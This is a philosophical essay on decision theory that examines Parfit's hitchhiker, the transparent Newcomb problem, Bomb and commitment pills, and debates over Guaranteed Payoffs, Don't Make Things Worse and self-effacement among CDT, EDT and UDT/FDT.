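Fred's willingness to return the $9 did him no good, because Alice would have paid him $20 anyway. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent's willingness to pay saves her life. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her into town if she will then go to a cash machine and give him $1,000. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it when she says she will. These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who also suppose that dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

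Once the hitchhiker is in town, she is safe whatever she does. The CDT agent keeps the $1,000 because paying would bring her nothing. The EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly say she will pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them to die.

Suppose the driver is as likely to misjudge someone who would pay as someone who wouldn't. Counting death as 0 and survival as $1,000,000, the two policies are worth

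$$\text{Pay: } 0.99 \times \$999{,}000 = \$989{,}010 \qquad\qquad \text{Refuse: } 0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}000$$

The UDT agent therefore pays, and would pay as long as the driver was right more than about 50.03% of the time. If the agent doesn't care about the driver and her choice has no later effects, paying violates both Guaranteed Payoffs and Don't Make Things Worse, because she knows that she is in town and that keeping the money would leave her $1,000 better off.

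This case needs a much less accurate predictor than Bomb does. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* imagines a driver who asks the agent whether she has really thought through what she will do, and watches her face as she answers. Her life is worth a thousand times what he asks for, so paying is the better policy if it raises her chance of rescue by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and many people could read a face well enough for that.

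### Two boxes the agent can see into

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the problem to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. He also gives a version without boxes, adapted from a story by the philosopher James Joyce. A rich psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her $1,000. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted that she would refuse the offer, and he now tells her whether he paid it.

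Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to accept, since doing so makes her $1,000 richer whether or not the million is there. CDT and EDT require the same. But if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, agents who always take one box average $990,000, and agents who always take both average $11,000. Evidential decision theorists often ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Greene points out that the question applies to both groups here.

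An agent can respond differently to a full box and an empty one, however, and her best policy depends on exactly what the predictor predicts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 *on seeing that both boxes are full*. Schwarz's demon puts in the million if she has predicted that the participant will take one box, but Schwarz doesn't specify what the participant sees in that prediction. The rule is therefore incomplete. Whether the demon predicts one box or two, she will be right about someone who takes one box when the second is full and both when it is empty, and wrong about someone who does the opposite.

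The table gives the average winnings under three rules the predictor might follow, each with a 1% error rate. The predictor may consider only how the agent would respond to a full box, consider only how the agent would respond to an empty box, or fill the box only if the agent would take one box in both situations.

| Takes if second box is full | Takes if second box is empty | Predictor considers response to full box | Predictor considers response to empty box | Predictor requires one-boxing in both |
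|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One | Both | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both | One | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the UDT agent leaves the $1,000 when she sees the million, but takes it when the second box is empty. If the predictor considers only her response to an empty box, she takes both boxes when both are full, and leaves the $1,000 when the second is empty. If the predictor requires one-boxing in both situations, she never takes the $1,000. Under either of the last two rules, about one UDT agent in a hundred sees an empty box and gets nothing, because she turns down the $1,000. Schwarz criticizes FDT for recommending one-boxing even when the second box is visibly empty, which is fair for these two rules but not for Yudkowsky and Soares's.

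Yudkowsky and Soares say that their version is precisely equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver rescues the agent if he predicts that she will give up $1,000 once she is in town, and the predictor fills the box if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 when it is full. The payoffs also match once we count the $1,000 that the hitchhiker has in the bank from the start. Adding it to the hitchhiker's two averages gives $990,010 and $11,000. These are the table's figures for an agent who takes both boxes when the second is empty and, when it is full, takes one or both, respectively.

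People nevertheless react differently to the two cases. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the usual view is that one should take both transparent boxes, yet many people think one should pay the driver. They suggest that people focus on the money left behind in the first case and on death in the desert in the second, and add that the hitchhiker would betray someone who saved her life by not paying. They conclude that intuitions that depend this much on how a case is described deserve little trust. If so, we should also put little trust in the intuition that one should pay the driver, which is the main reason for thinking that the hitchhiker case counts against Guaranteed Payoffs.

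### From the driver to the bomb

A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that getting out of the desert requires violating Guaranteed Payoffs, and concluded that it wasn't a very sound principle. This suggests a parity argument about Bomb. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver accepts that it can be rational to choose an act while knowing that another would have a better outcome. They therefore can't object to taking Left merely because it violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Burning to death is far worse than losing $1,000, but the same principle is at issue in both cases. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives Bomb two transparent boxes, as Bomb\* does, which makes the similarity easy to see.

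If paying is rational, the argument shows that Guaranteed Payoffs has exceptions, but not that taking Left is rational. MacAskill also objected that the recommendation to take Left was wildly implausible in itself, and someone who has given up Guaranteed Payoffs can still agree with him about that.

The two cases also differ in who makes the sacrifice. Of a hundred hitchhikers who would pay, ninety-nine reach town and hand over the money, because the driver judged them correctly. An agent who would take Left burns only if the predictor misjudged her. Bomb therefore resembles the version of the transparent Newcomb problem in which the predictor considers the response to an empty box, since there too an agent with the best policy has to act against her interests only when the predictor has made a mistake. Someone can consistently pay the driver without thinking that she should leave $1,000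 beside an empty box, provided she has a reason for treating the cases differently, and she may well have one.

### Calling payment irrational but fortunate

Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs can say that paying the driver is irrational, and that people who would pay are lucky to be that way. Schwarz takes this view of the transparent Newcomb problem. He says it is standard lore in decision theory that being irrational would sometimes be better, and he thinks it is rational to take both boxes even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

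The hitchhiker case doesn't refute this view, because Guaranteed Payoffs concerns the act in town, while the benefit comes from the disposition to pay. But the view has an uncomfortable consequence. If a hundred people who would pay and a hundred who wouldn't each met the driver, ninety-nine of the first group and one of the second would survive, and the view implies that only the survivor from the second group acts rationally in town.

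Greene explains the disagreement by comparing decision theory to a drug trial, in which the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. If the experimenter changes the act and keeps the prediction fixed, taking the extra $1,000 always leaves people $1,000 richer, whether or not they can see into the boxes. If she instead changes which decision theory people follow before the predictor examines them, those whose theory requires taking one box usually end up with $1 million. Both results correctly describe the effects of what the experimenter changed.

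This helps explain why each side finds the other baffling, but it doesn't settle which experiment the agent in front of the boxes should care about. She can still choose her act, but she can no longer choose what she was like when the predictor examined her. That seems a good reason for her to prefer the experiment that changes the act. Greene prefers the other because he wants a closer connection between rationality and success. He cites earlier philosophers who wanted the same, including David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, so the opposition to Guaranteed Payoffs isn't confined to LessWrong. He also reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who take one transparent box "insane."

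### Promises and debts

A defender of Guaranteed Payoffs can also agree that the hitchhiker should pay, if she would rather lose $1,000 than break her word. Like the proud Donald who refuses blackmail, a CDT agent with that preference will pay, and so survive, without violating the principle. Schwarz admits that the unselfish CDT agent he would build would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

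The hitchhiker's promise may explain people's different reactions to the two cases better than vivid details do. She gave her word to someone who then saved her life, while the person in front of the boxes has promised nothing. If people approve of her paying because she promised to, their approval is not evidence against Guaranteed Payoffs.

The solution depends on how strong the preference is. If keeping her word is worth $5,000 to a CDT agent, she will pay a driver who asks for $1,000, but a driver who asks for $10,000 will see that she wouldn't pay and will leave her behind. A UDT agent who cares nothing for promises would pay up to about $989,900 to a driver who predicts with 99% accuracy. To do as well at every price, the CDT agent would have to value her word almost as much as her life.

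In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also suggested removing the moral reasons from the case by replacing the driver with a mean AI system that isn't conscious. It demands that the agent burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before she reaches the cash machine, so she has nobody to repay or disappoint. Anyone who still thinks it rational to burn the money has clearly given up Guaranteed Payoffs, and the parity argument applies to them. I doubt as many people would be confident about this version as about the original.

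### Paying only for benefits already received

Someone could give up the principle and still take Right in Bomb by adopting the rule that one should carry out the best policy only if being disposed to follow it has already been beneficial. The Alignment Forum's page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the agent as making her sacrifice after the benefit. When she stands at the cash machine, being someone who pays has already saved her life. The agent looking at the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left.

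An agent who follows this rule pays the driver and declines the $1,000 when the other box is full. She takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty, takes Right in Bomb, refuses Omega's request for $100, and pays the blackmailer who has already threatened her. This fits many people's reactions to the cases quite well. But the sleeper in Bentham's Bulldog's case has enjoyed thirty years of waking life because of her disposition, so the rule requires her to cut off her leg.

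The rule also does worse than UDT on average. The predictor in Bomb will nearly always foresee that an agent who follows the rule would take Right, and charge her $100, and Omega will hardly ever give her $10,000. It is also hard to say why a past benefit should matter when the agent owes nobody anything. Paying the driver cannot bring about a rescue that has already happened, just as taking Left cannot remove a bomb that is already there. Those who defend Guaranteed Payoffs for this reason will reject the rule in both cases, while supporters of UDT will ask why it agrees with UDT in only some cases.

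### What you would have wanted to commit to

Carlsmith rejects CDT and finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive in the abstract, but says he would be happy to pay the driver. In the desert, he would willingly set up a costly device to make himself pay later, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't. It would be simpler to learn to make and keep commitments, a skill that is always available even when a bomb isn't.

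Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining dispute is about words. Both sides agree that it is better to be someone who pays, and that one should commit to paying if one can. They disagree about whether to call the payment rational or an irrational act that follows from a disposition worth having. Carlsmith doubts that there are deep facts about what is truly rational, so he doesn't find this question very interesting.

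But someone in town still has to decide whether to pay, whatever we call that decision, and Carlsmith accepts that such decisions can involve real conflict. In a case he calls Deterrence, the agent has a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to conquer the world intact, and won't invade if they predict that she would press the button when she saw them coming. She would rather be enslaved than dead, and would much rather be free. The aliens predict that she won't press it, and start to invade. He compares this to the position of nuclear-armed leaders. Anyone who would press the button when she saw the invasion faces this choice only because the aliens misjudged her. Deterrence is therefore closer to Bomb than to the hitchhiker, and it is much harder to be happy about carrying out the policy.

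Carlsmith also warns that people who take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but insist on Guaranteed Payoffs may end up taking both. Suppose the agent's great-grandfather made the prediction and left the boxes in the attic. She carries the closed box downstairs, opens it, and finds the million. She can still go back upstairs for the $1,000 without losing the million. If Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to go back, she will end up with both boxes, and her great-grandfather would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

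Greene mentions a principle, due to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, that makes the connection more exact. Under this principle, if you lack some information but can tell that one option would look best to you whatever the information turned out to be, you should choose that option. Together with Guaranteed Payoffs, this requires taking both boxes even when one is closed, as long as the choice can't affect the contents. An EDT agent can avoid this by denying that the principle applies when her choice is evidence about the missing information. Her position is consistent, but she has to take one box while knowing she would regret it as soon as she saw inside.

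Carlsmith doesn't consider violations of Guaranteed Payoffs a decisive objection to acting as you would have wanted to commit to acting. His main reservation is that he doesn't know how far back to look for those wishes, and choosing a prior for UDT raises the same difficulty. Just before the driver stopped, the hitchhiker would have wanted to commit to paying. Earlier, she might have wanted a policy of refusing even a free lift, to discourage her younger self from taking foolish trips into the desert. As a child she may have belonged to a religion that she now rejects, and she would hardly want to be bound by what she would have chosen then.

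He also worries that an agent who no longer refuses to burn value for certain has lost a basic check on her reasoning, and could talk herself into doing something very stupid. I think this is one of the better reasons for taking Guaranteed Payoffs seriously. But it supports treating the principle as a safeguard, which can have exceptions when the reasoning is as short and clear as the hitchhiker's.

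### Soares's reply

Nate Soares replied to Carlsmith in a series of notes, writing that supporters of FDT and similar theories "firmly deny that they pass up guaranteed payoffs." He thinks critics wrongly assume that the agent at the cash machine could keep the money and still be in town. That is impossible if the driver judged her correctly, because people who would keep the money die in the desert. He concludes that paying is the act with the higher payoff.

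He illustrated this with an offer. You may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. You might prefer the cookie, but choosing it would contradict the description of the offer, so you need to know what happens in that case before you can decide. The hitchhiker's situation is similar because the driver has already acted on what the hitchhiker is going to do. Unlike the offer, though, the story specifies that a hitchhiker who wouldn't pay dies.

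Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares divided the problem into cases. A driver who is right 99% of the time might reason correctly about the agent 98% of the time and toss a coin the other 2%. Everyone agrees that she should keep the money if he tossed a coin. Soares claimed to have a proof, which he had not checked formally, that the theories can therefore disagree only about the case where the driver reasoned correctly. In that case, Soares thinks she should imagine herself dying in the desert when she considers not paying.

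Carlsmith wondered whether the hitchhiker could instead reason that, since she is already in town, the driver must have been wrong about her if she keeps the money, and that keeping it is then the right choice. Soares answered that this treats the driver's accuracy as something she controls. He added that nobody he knew seriously defended a theory on which an agent takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem and both in the transparent one. Carlsmith pointed out that EDT is such a theory, and Soares agreed that he should have added conditions to exclude it.

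Soares's reply doesn't resolve the disagreement, but shifts it to what counts as part of the agent's state. Under MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should compare payoffs in the state she knows she is in. MacAskill would count being in town as part of that state, while Soares lets whether she is in town vary with her act. On Soares's reading, the principle forbids nothing that FDT recommends, so it can't test the theory. He accepts that critics could instead say he is wrong about what would happen if she didn't pay.

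Schwarz had already made this objection about the transparent boxes. Suppose the agent can see that the right-hand box is empty, and nothing she does can change that. It is natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get nothing. Schwarz allows another reading of "if she took only that box", on which she would get a million because the demon would have predicted her choice, but he thinks this reading is less natural, especially if the demon often makes mistakes.

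The driver's mistakes count against Soares too, just as the predictor's mistakes in Bomb count against the claim that there was never a bomb. If the agent at the cash machine keeps her money, she will be one of the few refusers the driver misjudged, and she will still be alive. A UDT agent can admit this and still pay, because paying was the best policy under her prior. But she then violates Guaranteed Payoffs, and has to explain why she should follow a policy she never bound herself to.

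## Committing in advance to a choice that makes things worse

If the hitchhiker had bound herself to pay while still in the desert, her payment would be easy to explain. Garfinkel accepted that such commitments can be rational, but in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion he used a two-stage case to argue that a rational commitment can still lead to an irrational act.

### The pill

Omega puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he predicts that you will open it, and a bomb if he predicts that you won't. He is wrong about one time in a trillion. You walk in and see a bomb. You will die painfully if you open the box, but if you leave, you will go home to your family and live a long and healthy life, which you badly want. Leaving doesn't cost you the $100 that MacAskill's agent pays. Garfinkel finds it deeply irrational to open the box, and thinks it matters that doing so would violate Don't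 Make Things Worse.

Before the prediction, you know that you would never open a box with a bomb in it, but you can take a pill that will turn you into someone who would. Garfinkel thinks it is rational to take the pill.

The numbers support him. Omega must be predicting what you would do on seeing a bomb, since everyone would open a box with a million dollars in it. With ε and *D* standing for the error rate and the cost of dying, as in the Bomb case, the two choices are worth

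$$\text{Pill: } (1-\varepsilon)\times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \varepsilon D \qquad\qquad \text{No pill: } \varepsilon\times \$1{,}000{,}000$$

With ε at one in a trillion, refusing the pill has an expected value of a ten-thousandth of a cent. If *D*, the loss from your death, is $10 million, the risk of dying from the pill is an expected loss of a thousandth of a cent, and taking it almost certainly gets you the million. Taking the pill is better unless *D* is above about 10¹⁸ dollars. CDT recommends taking it because doing so will cause Omega to make a different prediction.

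Garfinkel saw nothing very odd in the idea that it can be rational to commit to violating principles of rationality later. A commenter sympathetic to UDT thought the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves needed explaining, and attributed it to updating, which on this view changes what she cares about. But the earlier self wanted the disposition to open the box, not the act itself, because the disposition would influence Omega. If she could have kept the disposition and avoided the one case in a trillion where it kills her, she would have. Her values can stay the same throughout, even though she can influence the prediction when she takes the pill and no longer can by the time she sees the bomb.

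The pill also guarantees that the commitment works, which an ordinary resolution does not. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and argued with Garfinkel at length, described someone who resolves to take one box in a transparent Newcomb problem, finds the second box empty, and takes the $1,000 after all. She may feel that she was unlucky and is getting away with something. Bensinger thought she never had the policy she believed she had adopted. If the predictor considered how she would respond to an empty box, he probably foresaw that she would change her mind and left the box empty because of it.

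This is a good warning that resolving to do something is not the same as being committed to it. But it doesn't show that she was wrong to take the $1,000 after seeing the empty box, and Garfinkel's verdict on opening the box with the bomb is about that kind of choice.

### When the two principles conflict

Taking the pill violates a second principle, "Don't Commit to a Policy That In the Future Will Sometimes Make Things Worse" (Don't Commit), which Garfinkel stated in order to reject. Under this principle, it is irrational to commit to a policy that will sometimes output decisions that definitely make things worse. Garfinkel found Don't Make Things Worse strongly intuitive and had almost no intuition in favour of Don't Commit. He described the two as logically inconsistent, so he kept Don't Make Things Worse.

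The pill case doesn't show that the two principles are inconsistent, because someone who refuses the pill and then leaves the bomb alone obeys both. Refusing the pill is a terrible bet, but it doesn't *definitely* make things worse, because Omega might make a mistake. If it does, someone who refused gets the million, while someone who took the pill finds a bomb and opens the box anyway. The principles conflict only if refusing to commit is certain to make things worse.

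A hitchhiker with an infallible driver is in that position. Suppose that she can bind herself in the desert to pay $1,000 in town, that she won't pay unless she binds herself, and that the driver always knows whether she will pay. Survival is again worth $1,000,000 to her. She will end up with $999,000 if she binds herself and die if she doesn't, so not binding herself definitely makes things worse and violates Don't Make Things Worse. But once she is in town, paying will definitely leave her $1,000 poorer than keeping the money, so binding herself violates Don't Commit. She must either bind herself or not, so if at least one of these options is rational, one of the principles is false.

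This conflict disappears if the driver is right only 99% of the time, because he might misjudge her. She would then survive with all her money if she had refused to commit, and die if she had committed. A version of Don't Make Things Worse that required only near-certainty could still produce a conflict if the driver's mistakes were rare enough.

Unlike the Bomb case, the hitchhiker case still works when the predictor, here the driver, is infallible, because every hitchhiker who commits herself to paying reaches town and then has to pay.

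The same case shows that Don't Make Things Worse is incompatible with No Self-Effacement, the principle that if it is rational to commit to a procedure, every act the procedure outputs is rational. The conflict arises for any criterion of rightness that includes Don't Make Things Worse and on which the hitchhiker has at least one rational option in the desert.

1. Refusing to commit would definitely make things worse, so it is irrational.
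2. Her only other option is to commit, so committing is rational.
3. In town, paying would definitely make things worse, so it is irrational.
4. It is therefore rational for her to commit to a procedure that outputs an irrational act, which No Self-Effacement says is impossible.

The argument doesn't depend on causation. Under EDT, the hitchhiker should commit in the desert to paying and then keep the money in town, so EDT, like CDT, violates No Self-Effacement. Any new theory that kept Don't Make Things Worse would violate it too. UDT avoids the result because paying is rational under UDT.

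One could reject the second step and say that both of the hitchhiker's options are irrational. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, allows that in some problems an agent cannot rationally choose any act. But in his examples, settling on any act gives the agent a reason to change her mind, whereas the hitchhiker has no such reason once she decides to commit.

Soares would reject the third step. On his view, someone who kept the money would have died in the desert, so paying doesn't make things worse. If he is right, FDT satisfies both principles. His reply is more tempting when the driver is infallible, because then nobody can keep the money and be alive in town.

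A small change to the case blocks this reply. Suppose the hitchhiker can take a pill that will make her choose to pay, and the driver rescues exactly those people who have taken it, without considering what they will do. A hitchhiker could then take the pill and still keep her money without contradiction, perhaps because the pill was a dud.

In this version UDT also implies that paying is a mistake, because the policy with the best prospects is to take the pill and then keep the money. Yet UDT recommends the pill, even though she knows it will make her pay. So UDT doesn't satisfy No Self-Effacement in every case either. A defender could say that the pill leaves her no real choice in town, so her payment isn't a decision that anyone could call irrational. But a causal decision theorist can say the same about any commitment that really binds.

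### A plan that fails even though nothing new is learned

The hitchhiker learns between the desert and the town that the driver has rescued her. But under one form of CDT, a rational plan can include an irrational act even when the agent learns nothing along the way. Schwarz showed this with a case he adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

An agent faces two boxes, one closed and the other visibly empty. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The agent can take the closed box, take both, or toss a coin to decide. The predictor infallibly foresees which of these three the agent will choose, but not how the coin will land. Before anyone opens the closed box, the agent must also bet on whether the predictor got the number of boxes right. Betting that she did wins $25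 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoff of each plan, averaged over the coin toss if there is one.

| Plan | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
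| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose she has to choose a whole plan at once. If she plans to take one box and bet "right", she can be sure that the box is full. But if it is full, taking both and betting "wrong" would pay $175 instead of $125, so she has a reason to change her mind. The only plan that gives her no reason to change her mind is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". She will then think the box is as likely to be full as empty, which makes the plan worth $75, and no other plan looks better to her.

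She can do better by making the two choices separately. She takes only the closed box, confident that it is full, then bets that the predictor was right and leaves with $125. The form of CDT that Schwarz finds attractive requires this, because it picks the choice with the highest expected payoff among those that don't undermine themselves. So the only plan she could rationally choose in advance begins with a coin toss, which she ought not to make when she chooses separately.

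This agent shouldn't bind herself even if she can. Schwarz explains that controlling both choices at once is bad news for her, because the predictor then gives her a worse chance of a full box. The counterexample also depends on the version of CDT. A more permissive version, which allows any choice that doesn't undermine itself, lets her toss the coin and bet as planned. The hitchhiker's case, by contrast, is a problem for every theory that includes Don't Make Things Worse.

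### Son-of-CDT

Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a follower of CDT would choose to commit to. It takes one box in many Newcomb problems, but it isn't the same as UDT. A CDT agent will change how she makes decisions only where the change can cause a better outcome, so it matters when she makes the change.

Suppose she adopts son-of-CDT on Tuesday. One Newcomb predictor studied her on Monday and another will study her on Wednesday. Each is right 99% of the time about which boxes she will take, and on Friday she will face both pairs of boxes, with the usual $1,000 and possible $1,000,000 in each pair. On Tuesday she can no longer affect Monday's prediction. Let *p* be her probability that Monday's predictor filled the closed box. CDT then values the procedures she could adopt as follows:

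| Procedure adopted on Tuesday | Boxes from Monday's predictor | Boxes from Wednesday's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $990,000 |
| UDT | *p* × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

Son-of-CDT comes out best whatever *p* is. On Friday she will therefore take both boxes from Monday's predictor but only one from Wednesday's, although the two pairs look exactly alike and the predictors are equally accurate.

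But Monday's predictor is right 99% of the time about what people do on Friday, so she has usually foreseen the switch. Agents who adopt son-of-CDT on Tuesday average $11,000 from her boxes and $990,000 from the other pair, or $1,001,000 in total. Agents who adopt UDT on Tuesday average $1,980,000 in total.

Bensinger called son-of-CDT "in a sense the worst of both worlds." It earns less than FDT, as Monday's boxes illustrate, and it violates Don't Make Things Worse. An agent who adopted it before Omega's prediction would open the box with the bomb inside. Bensinger asked why someone who was drawn to CDT by Don't Make Things Worse, but had to give up that principle in practice, wouldn't switch to UDT.

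Bensinger also thought the cut-off was ugly. He imagined a woman who adopts son-of-CDT at the age of 20 and then has to decide whether to vote with a group of people who think as she does. He said she would cooperate if they had come to think alike during the summer after her birthday, but not if it had happened the summer before. Garfinkel doubted this. Changing her own procedure doesn't cause the other voters to change theirs, so she has no causal reason to take the similarity into account, whenever it arose.

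Garfinkel seems right about the voters, and his point makes the cut-off look less arbitrary. Son-of-CDT treats other people's behaviour differently according to whether it depends on the switch. The date matters only because the switch can't affect anything that happened before it. A causal decision theorist has a reason to draw the line there, though others may not find it convincing. Garfinkel said he couldn't see what was ugly about the procedure, and that its ugliness would in any case have little to do with whether the criterion recommending it was correct.

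He answered the charge that son-of-CDT earns less by saying that "gets the most expected utility" is ambiguous. By definition, son-of-CDT is the procedure whose adoption would cause the largest increase in expected utility. Another procedure may do better if one counts what adopting it is evidence for, or what depends on it in FDT's sense. But rejecting CDT as false because it recommends a procedure that does worse by those standards assumes that CDT's own standard is wrong, which a person who accepts CDT has no reason to grant.

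Bensinger suggested comparing the actual average utility of different agents, because the theories disagree about what expected utility is. Garfinkel replied that even FDT judges a decision by its expected value, and that nobody wants to call someone rational for taking bad gambles and getting lucky. This reply isn't very convincing, because averaging over many agents removes the luck.

Choosing which agents to average over is harder. Among people about whom Monday's predictor made the same prediction, followers of son-of-CDT leave with $1,000 more than followers of UDT. UDT's followers do better only when the average includes everyone, because far more of them have a full box. Greene illustrated this choice between comparisons with drug trials.

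Garfinkel also distinguished between committing oneself to a procedure and building one into another agent. In his example, a person builds twin AI systems and wants both to do well in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Her design causes the behaviour of both systems, so under CDT she should make them cooperate with each other. But if one of the twins already exists and is choosing a procedure for itself, it can't change what the other will do, so under CDT it should commit to defecting. Garfinkel therefore suspected that the rival criteria would mostly agree about which procedures to build into AI systems, even if they disagreed about which acts are rational.

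### From lower utility to the falsity of CDT

Garfinkel took the familiar argument that CDT must be wrong because its followers end up poorer, and set it out step by step to find out what it assumes:

1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use CDT as their decision procedure get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whatever procedure will get them the most expected lifetime utility.
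3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as their procedure, that theory is not the correct criterion of rightness.
5. So CDT is not the correct criterion of rightness.

A causal decision theorist can accept the first three steps, at least for agents who will meet predictors in the future. The pill case is an example of the first step. The second step is roughly what CDT implies about choosing a procedure, if "expected utility" has its causal meaning. Garfinkel noted that the steps leave the meaning of "expected utility" open, but he didn't think this mattered much to the argument. Agents should stop using CDT under either meaning, switching to son-of-CDT by causal standards and to UDT by UDT's standards.

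The argument then depends on the fourth step, which Garfinkel identified with No Self-Effacement. But his wording of the step is stronger than the principle he stated elsewhere. Suppose an agent finds a shortcut that always picks the same act as CDT but takes half the time. She should use the shortcut instead of the causal calculation. By the fourth step, this would show that CDT is false, even though the shortcut never leads her to do anything that CDT calls irrational.

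The conclusion follows if the argument uses No Self-Effacement in its usual form and adds that the better procedure sometimes outputs acts that CDT condemns, as the hitchhiker's payment shows. But the hitchhiker case also shows that anyone who accepts Don't Make Things Worse has to reject No Self-Effacement, so the repaired argument gives Garfinkel no reason to change his mind. He thought the choice between the two principles came down to intuition, and said he knew of nothing else to appeal to.

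Bensinger denied that he needed any premise about self-effacement. He thought he could refute someone who holds CDT as a criterion and recommends son-of-CDT as a procedure just by pointing out that son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. This argument replaces the fourth step with the premise that the correct criterion recommends whichever procedure earns the most on average. As with Monday's boxes, causal decision theorists will reply that this average isn't the right measure of what an agent gains by adopting a procedure.

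The other half of Bensinger's charge, that son-of-CDT makes things worse, is even harder to turn into a refutation. Garfinkel tried the following argument. CDT implies that it is rational to commit to son-of-CDT, which sometimes outputs decisions that definitely make things worse. Don't Make Things Worse implies that those decisions are irrational. To conclude that CDT is false, one has to add that a correct criterion never recommends a procedure with irrational outputs. But that is No Self-Effacement, which is inconsistent with Don't Make Things Worse, so the argument's premises can't all be true.

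### Acts, policies and rational people

Another participant in the discussion suggested a more modest use for Bensinger's complaint. People find CDT attractive partly because it satisfies Don't Make Things Worse, but the procedure that CDT recommends doesn't satisfy it. The intuition fully supports CDT only if it is about acts and not procedures, and intuitions are probably not that precise.

Garfinkel replied that his were, since he felt so differently about the two principles. He saw no reason to believe that everyone who found one principle intuitive ought to find the other about as intuitive. If that were true, he said, the objection would work, because the principles conflict and the intuition in favour of Don't Make Things Worse would cancel itself out.

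The other participant thought Don't Commit stated the idea poorly and offered two alternatives: if a decision would definitely make things worse, then taking it "is not good policy," or "a rational person would not take that decision." Both sound about as plausible as Garfinkel's original wording. The participant thought that only cases such as Newcomb's problem make people notice that following a good policy, or being a rational agent, can differ from choosing rationally in the moment.

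Each rewording can be read in two ways. "Not good policy" may just mean "unwise", which repeats the original principle. If it is a claim about policies, the hitchhiker is a counterexample, because paying in town makes her poorer, yet paying is the best policy she could have. "A rational person" may mean someone whose every act is rational, in which case the sentence adds nothing, or someone with the dispositions it would be rational to choose. A person with those dispositions would take Garfinkel's pill, and would open the box if Omega ever made a mistake.

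The rewordings do show that agreeing with Don't Make Things Worse on first hearing is weak evidence for it. Someone who has never thought about predictors can't be expected to know whether she is agreeing with a claim about acts, policies or people, and two of those claims are false if it is rational to accept a loss in exchange for a good disposition. Garfinkel's judgement about the bomb is better evidence, because he still found the particular act irrational after accepting that it was rational to take the pill. The participant was willing to believe that Garfinkel had this intuition, and doubted only that most people's intuitions were so specific.

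Even if the participant is right about most people, this does little to support UDT directly. Under UDT, the hitchhiker should both adopt the policy of paying and actually pay, so UDT conflicts with the intuition whether the intuition is about acts or policies. CDT conflicts with it only if it is about policies. The participant conceded that the intuition still supports CDT over FDT, though less strongly than Garfinkel thought.

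## Whether self-effacement counts against a decision theory

Garfinkel kept Don't Make Things Worse and gave up No Self-Effacement, and he thought moral philosophy gave some support for this choice. Philosophers have long known that utilitarianism can imply that people shouldn't reason as utilitarians, and few think this refutes it. He quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, according to which a criterion can be "self-effacing without being self-refuting". He asked why people should treat self-effacement as decisive against theories of rational choice if they don't treat it as decisive against moral theories.

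### Moral theories that advise against themselves

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also the source of the hitchhiker, contains the best-known discussion of such theories. Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well than they otherwise would. Such a theory may also be self-effacing.

Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he took from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, but the foolish things he does while it lasts are still irrational. Parfit called this rational irrationality.

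Another of Parfit's cases is close to Bomb. Two people share an island, and one of them has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. The other escapes a life of forced labour by becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the first man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit held that it would be irrational to refuse him the coconut, even though it was rational to become someone who would refuse.

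Derek Parfit imagined that Satan rules the universe, knows which theory of rationality is true, and makes anyone who believes it do badly by its standards. Satan can't change which theory is true, but he could do this to any theory. So being indirectly self-defeating in some possible circumstances can't show that a theory is false.

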